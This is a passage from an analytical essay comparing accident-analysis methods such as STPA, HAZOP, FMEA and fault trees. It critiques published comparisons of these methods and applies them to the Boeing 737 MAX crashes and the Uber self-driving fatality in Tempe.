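An STPA may produce hundreds of scenarios with no estimate of how likely each one is. If a company can correct only some of them, a fault tree with good data can help it decide which to correct first.

Leveson deliberately defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the likelihood and severity of failures. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she argues that historical data describe only the past, whereas new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. Thomas and Teikari think engineers who find a flaw should correct it, not estimate its probability. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery. Its manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

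The Moerdijk explosion supports Leveson's case. Shell's analysts excluded an ethylbenzene explosion from their safety studies because they thought it highly unlikely, although they knew the effects would be huge. Their low estimate depended on the same false belief that led to the accident, and they didn't investigate further because of that estimate.

This is a good reason not to discard a scenario because of a guessed probability, but some probabilities are still useful. As in the pump example, knowing how often the dangerous conditions arise can help an owner decide whether to keep a plant running until engineers correct a flaw. Engineers can use STPA to find scenarios, estimate probabilities where they have data, and rank the remaining scenarios by how severe the loss would be and how easily they could prevent it.

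### Judgement in drawing the control structure

Two analysts may draw different control structures for the same company. Leveson had to infer much of Shell's control structure from the official report, the company's website and her general knowledge of the industry. She writes that her diagram "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell". She thinks the mismatch matters little, because somebody should have held each responsibility, wherever it appeared in the diagram.

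That is a fair defence of her list of missing controls, but recommendations need to be more accurate. If nobody had the job of reviewing start-up instructions, the company should create that job. If a reviewer approved bad instructions, as happened at Shell, the company has to find out what the reviewer knew and what they had time to check.

The analyst also needs help from people who know the technology. Leveson says she knows very little about chemical engineering, and she left the detailed equipment changes to a qualified chemical engineer. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* considers STAMP demanding because the analyst must model a whole socio-technical system. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) is more encouraging about STPA, saying that it takes expertise to use well but gives beginners a structure to start with. However, it is sceptical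 of modelling people in the same way as other controllers. People can hide bad news from a supervisor or agree with colleagues to ignore an instruction, and an analyst who draws people and machines as identical boxes may overlook this difference.

An auditor can rely less on one person's judgement by asking managers and operators to draw the control structure separately. If they name different people as responsible for the same check, the auditor has found a weakness, whichever drawing is correct.

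## Whether STAMP-based analysis finds causes that older methods miss

STPA takes training and time, so an organisation that already uses fault trees or another established method needs a reason to adopt it. The reason Leveson gives in her 2026 article is that the established methods no longer cover the causes of modern accidents. Her argument has four steps:

1. Fault-tree analysis, FMEA and similar methods assume that accidents begin with failures, or with deviations from normal operation that lead to failures.
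2. Many losses now happen without any failure.
3. Engineers who use these methods therefore miss many causes.
4. Engineers who use STPA find those causes.

The first step is too strong for fault trees, which can include a missing requirement if the analyst thinks of it. The counts of accident causes support the second step better for some kinds of system, such as spacecraft software, than for others. But even if both steps were true, the last two would not follow. A good engineer might notice a missing requirement while using any method, and an STPA user might overlook it, so the only way to tell whether STPA helps people find more causes is to compare what they produce with each method. Anyone who wanted to abandon the older methods would also have to show that STPA users find everything those methods reveal.

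### How a HAZOP works

The main alternative to STPA in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at ICI, Kletz's company, developed in the 1960s. A team of specialists goes through a plant's design one section at a time. They combine guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to form deviations, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would happen next and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. If the safeguards are inadequate, the team records an action. In his review for VTT, a Finnish research centre, Teikari notes that only the leader needs much experience of the method, while the other members need to know the plant.

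HAZOP can find hazards that involve no component failure. If a program holds back cooling water, a team that understands the program can record this as "less flow". The team at the batch reactor asked this kind of question but did not know how the computer worked.

The method is weaker when the designers' intention is wrong, because it looks for deviations from that intention. If they intended a valve to stay open when it should close, the open valve is not a deviation. The team might still find the problem indirectly, for instance by asking what could cause "more pressure" further along the pipe, but the guidewords do not prompt the team to look for it directly.

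### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FTA, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The methods were rotated among the groups so that each system was analysed with all three. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

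| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, fault trees and FMEA by having students list requirements with each. Students listed about 19 requirements with STPA for every 10 with fault trees, and the differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant. STPA took the longest, but students listed roughly 10 per cent more requirements per hour with it than with FMEA. They did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use than the other methods.

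The first column of scores, labelled "recall" in the paper, does not show that students using STPA found requirements that the others missed. The three averages add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if the researchers had counted a requirement found by two groups only once in the total. So either no two groups listed the same requirement, which is hard to believe when all three studied the same train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the score measures only how many requirements each group listed. The experiment also had no list of known flaws to check the students' work against.

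The second column is more relevant to missed causes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those concerning missing inputs or wrong outputs. On average, the students found only 70 per cent of the types with STPA, compared with 63 per cent with FMEA. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only three reports for each method. The researchers also took the types partly from a classification of control flaws in Leveson's own book, so the scoring may have favoured STPA, whose instructions include looking for those flaws.

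Fault trees did worst on both measures, but they were poorly suited to the task, which was to produce a broad list of requirements rather than explain one known event.

The experiment may also have underestimated STPA. None of the students reported knowing it beforehand, whereas a few had studied FTA or FMEA, and on average they used almost all of the two hours. Leveson similarly complains that published comparisons with HAZOP often use inexperienced STPA teams and very simple systems.

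### FMEA with software included

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, concluded instead that the two methods gave similar results. They studied a car's forward collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had published an STPA of this system in 2014. The team carried out an FMEA of it and compared the results in detail, without trying to score the methods.

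Their FMEA covered more than broken parts. They assigned a function to each component, including the software, and asked how that function could go wrong. One failure mode was unnecessary braking, which could result from a defect in the software that determines brake pressure. They also considered faulty interfaces, late signals and attackers impersonating a measuring device. They scored each failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplied the scores to get a risk number between 1 and 125.

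Leveson writes that engineers have tried to extend the older techniques to software but that no attempt has succeeded in practice. The FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues is evidence against such a broad claim. But it was one analysis of a fairly small system, and the team did the STPA first, so what they learned from it could have helped them with the FMEA. The comparison concerned the equipment in a car, so it also provides little evidence about the management and regulatory causes that STAMP's supporters most want to include.

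### The fertiliser plant

Leveson relies most on a 2022 comparison of HAZOP and STPA, which she calls the most scientific and useful one available. It covered the system that removes carbon dioxide from the process gas at a fertiliser plant.

Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team led by people with decades of experience studied this system. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, controls and procedures, and independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. A hydrogen fire later occurred during operation. None of the 436 actions covered one of the contributing factors, a missing requirement to shut off a supply of seal gas whenever the methanator, another reactor in the plant, tripped.

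The researchers then asked an experienced STPA team to analyse the same system without telling them about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. They could ask specific questions that arose from their analysis, but the answers could use only information from before the plant started operating. The team identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that would have prevented it.

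This comparison is good evidence that an STPA team can find a real and costly flaw that a competent HAZOP team has missed. It is much weaker evidence that STPA is generally better. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP.

Suppose that 100 plants each have one hidden flaw, and that a HAZOP team and an STPA team each have a 50% chance of finding it. The HAZOP teams find 50 of the flaws, and the owners correct them. The other 50 plants have accidents. If STPA teams then study those 50 plants, they will find about 25 flaws that HAZOP missed. The comparison will include no flaws that HAZOP found and STPA would have missed, because the owners corrected those. A second set of HAZOP teams would also find about 25. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second attempt, the researchers needed a new HAZOP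 team that knew as little about the fire as the STPA team did.

The STPA team's questions may also have helped. The team asked them after the fire, so someone who knew about it could have given a hint just by answering one question more fully than another.

The type of flaw does give some reason to think the method made a difference. The valve did what the designers had intended, so the guidewords would not have led the HAZOP team directly to the flaw. The researchers reported that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered several other problems of this type, including unsafe or missing controller logic, conflicting commands from two controllers, and an automatic trip that works in every case except one. Both teams found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves.

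Leveson does not report how many of the 436 actions the STPA team also produced, or how many of that team's recommendations proved unnecessary. Without those numbers, an owner cannot tell what using STPA alone would have missed. A team can also find more flaws just by writing a longer list, but someone then has to check every item.

### Who ran the comparisons

The authors' names are scrambled in Leveson's reference for the fertiliser study, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, who as one of STPA's developers would have had a professional interest in the result.

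Other favourable comparisons also came from people close to the method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 report in which Leveson, Thomas and others compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process for safety assessment, which includes FTA and FMEA. They used an aircraft's wheel brakes as the example and concluded that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. Peper compared STPA with another approach in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (2017), a thesis at MIT, where Leveson works. One of the three people who tried out the Stuttgart student experiment beforehand was developing software for STPA.

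Developers can influence a comparison without meaning to, through the system they choose, the categories they count and the effort they put into the rival method. That does not make their results wrong, and their involvement can be hard to avoid. STPA is newer than its rivals, and many of the people who can use it well learned it from its inventors, so a comparison without them might end up testing beginners' use of the method. *STAMP - Holistic System Safety Approach or Just Another Risk Model?*, by researchers outside MIT, found STAMP useful on an oil and gas case, but a single case cannot show how often it would outperform another model. Sulaman and his colleagues, who worked at universities in Sweden and Austria and a testing consultancy, found little difference between the methods.

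A fairer trial would use designs with several known flaws, some involving broken parts and some not. The developers could lead the STPA team and experienced practitioners could lead the others. People with no stake in the result would then check each team's list against the known flaws and count the false alarms.

### Would a second team find the same flaws?

None of these comparisons had two teams apply STPA to the same system. Each Stuttgart group used it on a different system, and the fertiliser study had a single STPA team. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a second team would have found the missing valve requirement.

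The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, studied whether its staff could learn STPA and use it consistently. Its report suggested that the method could simplify the regulator's guidance on digital control systems. It also noted that participants experienced in other methods already knew those methods' limitations, which may have made them more receptive to a new one. Their approval is a reason to try STPA, but it does not show how closely their analyses agreed.

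A separate NRC study shows how to measure this. It tested methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how likely operators are to make particular errors. Several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate differences between the methods from differences between the analysts. They could also identify the parts of each method that people applied in different ways. An earlier international study had left some of these questions unresolved.

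The same design would suit STPA, CAST and AcciMap, because all three depend on an analyst's judgement about what to draw. Claims that these methods are thorough are much easier to find than figures on how closely their users agree.

Agreement between teams would also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both had missed. Suppose one STPA team lists 40 dangerous scenarios in a plant, another lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 40 scenarios, or three-quarters. If it found the same proportion of all the scenarios, there are about 50 ÷ 0.75 = 67 in total. The teams found 60 between them, which leaves about seven that neither team found. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will usually be too low, because a scenario that is hard for one team to imagine is probably hard for the other too.

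### Using the methods together

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, sponsored an evaluation of hazard-analysis methods for digital controls in nuclear plants. The evaluators asked, among other things, whether a method could reveal new kinds of failure in digital equipment, show how digital and other parts affect one another, and help engineers decide which risks to deal with first. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that STPA and fault tree analysis both did well, but neither was sufficient alone. STPA was much better at revealing new digital problems, while fault trees showed which combinations of events would disable the plant's equipment.

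Williams and Clark of Sandia National Laboratories describe a method that combines STPA with fault tree analysis. Engineers draw the control structure over the plant's piping diagram and list the hazardous commands, as in STPA. They also draw an ordinary fault tree, add the hazardous commands to it as undeveloped events (events whose causes they have yet to analyse), and work out the minimal cut sets.

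Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic feedwater system, which carries heat away from a reactor through two steam generators. The top event was the loss of both generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 minimal cut sets, all consisting of hardware failures. The combined tree had 256:

- 36 contained only hardware failures, and were the same as before;
- 120 combined hardware failures with hazardous commands;
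- 100 contained only hazardous commands.

One hazardous command can appear in many cut sets, so the increase does not mean that the engineers found 220 new causes. The system was also fictional, so nobody could check the extra combinations against real incidents. But the combined tree showed that eight of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the cut sets, which a list of hazardous commands would not have shown. A plant with limited money for computer security could therefore concentrate on the other ten, at least for this top event.

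The combined method stops before the last step of STPA, in which analysts work out why a controller might give a hazardous command. The Finnish review shows what that step can add. It describes an STPA of the valve that shuts off steam from a nuclear plant's steam generator. A fault tree might contain a single event, "operator does not close valve". The STPA lists possible reasons:

- the operator is waiting for the automatic protection system to act;
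- the screen has frozen;
- the instruments contradict one another;
- the operator hesitates because an unnecessary shutdown would cost the company money.

Each of these needs a different remedy. Better training, for example, would not fix a frozen screen. The list does not show whether the plant would survive if the valve stayed open, but a fault tree is meant to show this.

HAZOP can also miss combinations of faults. Nitrogen+Syngas (2019), a trade magazine, reported on an ammonia-plant explosion that a HAZOP would probably not have predicted, because teams seldom consider two faults at once. A fault tree can show such combinations, so even when the cause HAZOP misses is a failure, the remedy may be to add a second method rather than replace HAZOP.

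The experiments do not confirm Teikari's expectation that STPA will, in theory, reveal everything that HAZOP and FMEA do and more, which would make those two methods unnecessary. The students in Stuttgart missed some types of requirement when they used STPA, and nobody has reported how much of the fertiliser plant's HAZOP the STPA team reproduced. Teikari himself thinks that fault trees are better suited to detailed analysis of single failures. NEI 20-07, a guideline from the American nuclear industry's trade association, likewise combines STPA with probabilistic risk assessment.

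The methods are also useful at different times. Leveson points out that the older ones need a fairly detailed design, whereas engineers can begin an STPA with only a concept. On a new plant, they could use STPA first, while a missing requirement costs little to correct, and add FMEA and fault trees once they have chosen the pumps and valves and can look up their failure rates.

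## The Boeing 737 MAX and Uber accidents analysed by source

Official investigators have described the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber accidents in enough detail to try both fault trees and STAMP on them. False sensor readings triggered a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX, and two airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car driven by Uber's software killed a woman who was crossing a road. Requirements flaws and operator handling contributed in both cases. A component also failed on the 737 MAX, but investigators found no failed component in the Uber case.

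### The false readings and the two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. The larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail.

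The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS lowered the nose only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. If the pilots raised the nose with their electric switches and the measured angle was still high, MCAS lowered it again after five seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

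According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, mechanics fitted a miscalibrated sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX and nobody noticed the fault. On the next flight the sensor read about 20° higher than the other one, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The captain disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. He reported some of the warnings after landing. But the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the Indonesian finding that the aircraft's log did not mention the procedure he had used or the continuous stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The mechanics did not correct the fault.

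A different crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly on the last few occasions, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off, 59.2° above the reading from the right one. After MCAS had lowered the nose twice, the crew apparently used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric commands to raise the nose, so somebody had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board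 died.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not, and rated it "major", which is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard may make an aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work, and its probability must be remote. A higher rating would have imposed stricter requirements and would probably have made it harder for Boeing to justify relying on one sensor.

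The rating depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do:

1. They would readily notice an unintended movement of the stabiliser, because a wheel beside them would turn, the controls would become heavier or the aircraft would change course.
2. They would immediately counter it, without needing exceptional skill or strength.
3. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches.
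4. The aircraft would therefore return to level flight.

Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, as FAA guidance allowed. It also tested the hazard in a simulator, where engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it but did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single problem the simulator pilots had faced. In 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, and it kept the same hazard rating after pilots had assessed the change in a simulator.

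The assumption that pilots would respond immediately was an environment assumption in Jackson and Zave's terms, and it was false. The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match it on any of the three flights, including the one that landed safely. Somebody could have questioned it beforehand, since a joint FAA-industry study had warned in 2002 that manufacturers needed better ways to predict how pilots would respond to failures.

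### Two analyses of the 737 MAX

A fault tree for these crashes could have the top event "crew loses control after MCAS lowers the nose". Below it, an AND gate would join two events: MCAS keeps lowering the nose when it should not, and the crew does not stop it in time. The first requires a false high reading from the sensor MCAS is using, which could come from miscalibration, damage or faulty wiring. The second could happen because the crew does not recognise the problem, acts too late, or reconnects the motor. Each minimal cut set would pair one cause of the false reading with one of these crew failures.

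An analyst who multiplied the probability of a false reading by the probability that the crew fails to stop MCAS, as if the two were independent, would underestimate the risk, because the false reading also causes the alarms that distract the crew. Suppose the analyst assumed that one crew in 1,000 would fail. Two of the three crews that the NTSB describes failed, which is nearly 700 times the assumed rate. Three flights are too few for a reliable estimate, and investigators studied them because two had crashed, so the true rate was probably lower than two in three, though clearly far higher than 1 in 1,000.

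The tree leads to recommendations about the aircraft and its crew. MCAS should compare both sensors and should not keep repeating its command, mechanics should check the calibration of replacement sensors, and pilots should practise handling the failure with all its alarms. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser.

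In a STAMP control structure, MCAS and the pilots are two controllers of the same stabiliser. The angle of attack in MCAS's process model was far above the true angle, and lowering the nose would have been correct if the reading had been accurate. The Lion Air pilots' mental model did not include MCAS, because Boeing had not disclosed it. When they raised the nose, MCAS lowered it again after five seconds.

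The airline is above the pilots in the structure. It trains them, maintains the aircraft, and depends on the log for feedback about faults. Boeing supplies the design and the manuals, and the FAA approves the design using Boeing's safety assessments. The assessment of MCAS left out the other alarms, so the FAA had inadequate feedback about how pilots would respond.

An investigator using this structure would ask who should have tested the assumption about pilots. The NTSB did not present its work as a STAMP analysis, but its seven recommendations address that question, and all of them are to the FAA. They ask it to:

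- make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every possible alert included, make other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, and tell foreign regulators about the problem;
- develop tested methods for predicting pilots' responses, and write them into its rules;
- set standards for systems that tell pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound, and then require such systems on airliners.

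None of the seven recommendations is for a better sensor. An investigator limited to naming one cause could use the fault tree to justify choosing MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, or the control structure to justify choosing the approval of a design whose safety depended on an untested assumption about people.

### Disagreement over the cause

The official investigators also disagreed about how many causes to name. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They saw Boeing as the catalyst but thought the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The ninth factor included the crew's difficulty managing the alarms and one another's work. The crew had shown similar weaknesses in training.

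The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named a single probable cause. As quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, it was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands after a false sensor reading, together with an "unrecoverable activation system". The NTSB objected that the crew's handling should also count as a cause. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that French investigators agreed with the NTSB about the pilots, and that neither agency disputed Boeing's role.

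The earlier Lion Air crew recovered from repeated MCAS activations, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for MCAS in general. The Ethiopian pilots did much of what Boeing expected when they used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still difficult to hold level. Calling the crash pilot error would leave out this difficulty, which might have made them want the electric motor back.

### How Uber's software classified a pedestrian

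At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division was testing its software in a modified Volvo XC90, which was approaching at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

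| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
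| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors therefore detected her in good time, but the software did not determine that she was crossing. One reason was that whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. This happened several times as she moved steadily across the road.

The other reason was that the software predicted paths partly from what each kind of object normally does. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, assigned unknown objects no goal, and assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

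This was a requirements flaw because Uber should reasonably have foreseen people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber trained the drivers for these encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course, but did not properly provide for them in the software.

The car had no mechanical defect, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. The wrong classifications could also count as a component failure if the specification required correct ones, but the NTSB treated them as a limitation that Uber should have expected in experimental software and protected people against.

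### The delayed braking

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the safety driver could take over. It did not warn the driver that this second had begun. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

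Uber added the delay to prevent the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist, because such braking could itself cause a crash. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, without the delay, braking within these limits from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the accident, the car would have hit the pedestrian at a little over 20 mph, which she would have been much more likely to survive.

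The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to decide between conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. But when a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the accident, Uber and Volvo found a way to run both systems together.

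### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly.

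The operator committed a violation by watching the programme, because Uber prohibited phone use. The NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring of a system that rarely goes wrong. Both descriptions can be right, as she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which may have made the rule seem unnecessary.

Uber had reason to expect such behaviour, because it had caught 18 of its safety drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Each car had carried a second employee, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber simplified this task so that the driver could do it, and removed the second employee in autumn 2017. Its self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had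 no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

### Two analyses of the Tempe crash

A fault tree could start with "car hits a pedestrian crossing its path". An AND gate would require three defences to fail: Uber's software does not avoid the pedestrian, Volvo's system does not brake, and the safety driver does not intervene in time. Because Uber had switched off Volvo's system, the second failure was certain, which left only two defences.

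The driver was a weak safeguard, because a driver who looks away for a third of the time can prevent at most about two-thirds of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause. If a second person had looked away equally often and independently, both would have been looking away only about one-ninth of the time. The tree therefore supports bringing back the second person, monitoring the driver's gaze and switching on Volvo's brakes, as well as correcting the software. Uber did all of this after the crash. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the collision, but by then the engineers knew exactly which situation the software had to handle.

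The control structure helps show why the remaining defences were weak. The software and the safety driver shared control of the car. The driver was expected to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when one began, and she left the driving to it. Supervisors were responsible for making sure she paid attention but rarely used the cameras that would have shown them whether she did. Uber had no safety department to question its managers' decision about how many people to put in each car. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or describe its precautions, and federal regulators only invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments.

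The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Toxicology tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgement. A fault tree could support the same choice of probable cause, because the driver was the last defence still in place. An investigator using the control structure would more naturally choose Uber's decision to depend on a lone driver without checking that she was watching.

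As at Cali, the recommendations covered more than the probable cause. In two of its six recommendations, the NTSB asked the federal regulator to require safety assessments and evaluate them. In two others, it asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them. It also asked an association of state officials to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks.

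### Macrae's five sources of risk

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, reanalysed the Tempe crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He coded 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's safety reviews and press reports based on interviews with staff, and grouped what he found into five sources of risk:

- *Structural* risks arise from how the parts of a system depend on one another. At Uber, a classification error prevented the software from predicting a path, which in turn prevented early braking.
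- *Organisational* risks arise from how people arrange and supervise the work, such as Uber's removal of the second employee.
- *Technological* risks arise from what the equipment can and cannot do, such as the software's loss of an object's earlier positions.
- *Epistemic* risks arise from what people know or fail to find out about the system.
- *Cultural* risks arise from shared values, beliefs and habits.

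The initials give the framework its name, SOTEC. It covers more than component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling, and includes matters that a technical analysis could easily leave out. For instance, Macrae found that Uber could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests. He called this *test permeability* because a programming mistake could reach the street so quickly. He also cites reports that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars.

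The framework is less suitable for counting causes, because the same fact can fall under several sources. Macrae lists the one-second delay as structural because it let a small problem grow, as organisational because nobody had arranged for the driver to be warned of it, and as technological because it made the car ignore a hazard. He derived the categories from a single crash and calls them provisional. Other researchers had also used the crash as a test case, and Macrae cites a 2019 study by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues among the work that showed the variety of weaknesses behind it.

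In his essay *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Macrae argues that people who investigate AI accidents should follow the example of air-crash investigators, who look at the whole system and do not assign blame. Otherwise, he thinks, they will concentrate on finding and removing one deviant person or part. The Tempe investigation supports his argument, since the NTSB learned far more than it would have by examining only the driver's actions. But air-crash investigators can also disagree about whether one part of the system was to blame, as they did over the Ethiopian crash.

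### Removing one source at a time

One way to test whether a source was the main cause is to ask whether the accident would have happened without it. The answers for these cases are judgements, but the investigations provide evidence for most of them.

| Source removed | 737 MAX | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | With correct readings, MCAS would not have acted on either flight | No failure recorded |
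| Requirements flaw | If MCAS had compared two sensors, it could have rejected the false readings | If the software had kept her earlier positions and allowed for crossings, it would probably have braked in time |
| Operator handling | Early and lasting use of the cutout switches would probably have saved the Lion Air flight, and perhaps the Ethiopian one | An attentive driver would probably have avoided her or reduced the impact |

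Removing any one of the three sources would probably have prevented at least the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, and removing either of the two present in the Tempe accident would probably have prevented the death. Each source was probably a necessary condition, and necessary conditions cannot be ranked. Anyone who says that pilots or software "mainly" caused one of these accidents must be using another standard and should say which.

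For safety, a better way to rank the sources is by how many future accidents fixing each one would prevent. By this standard, the requirements flaw was the main source of the 737 MAX crashes. A new sensor would have protected one aircraft until the next false reading, and better handling would have depended on every crew diagnosing a confusing emergency within minutes. A corrected MCAS would protect every aircraft that had it, regardless of which sensor failed or who was flying.

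For Tempe, the same standard instead favours operator handling as the main source. Uber was testing unfinished software, which certainly contained other flaws that nobody had found. Programming the software to allow for people who cross away from crosswalks would have protected the next such pedestrian, but not somebody endangered by a different flaw. An attentive safety driver could have protected both. The standard doesn't favour simply replacing the driver, though, because the next one would have had the same monotonous job, lack of warnings and supervisors who rarely checked. Uber could have prevented more accidents by changing those conditions, or by keeping its cars off public roads until it had done so.

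## Applying the accident models to machine-learned components

A *machine-learned component* is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than wrote out as rules. When such a part gives a wrong output, such as classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle, investigators can blame the part, its requirements or the people who deployed it. Which of these they blame depends on a few facts, which developers often have not recorded.

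### Classifying one missed case

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, estimates how likely a premature baby is to develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alarm is meant to prompt doctors to run tests before they would otherwise suspect anything, but the doctors make the decisions.

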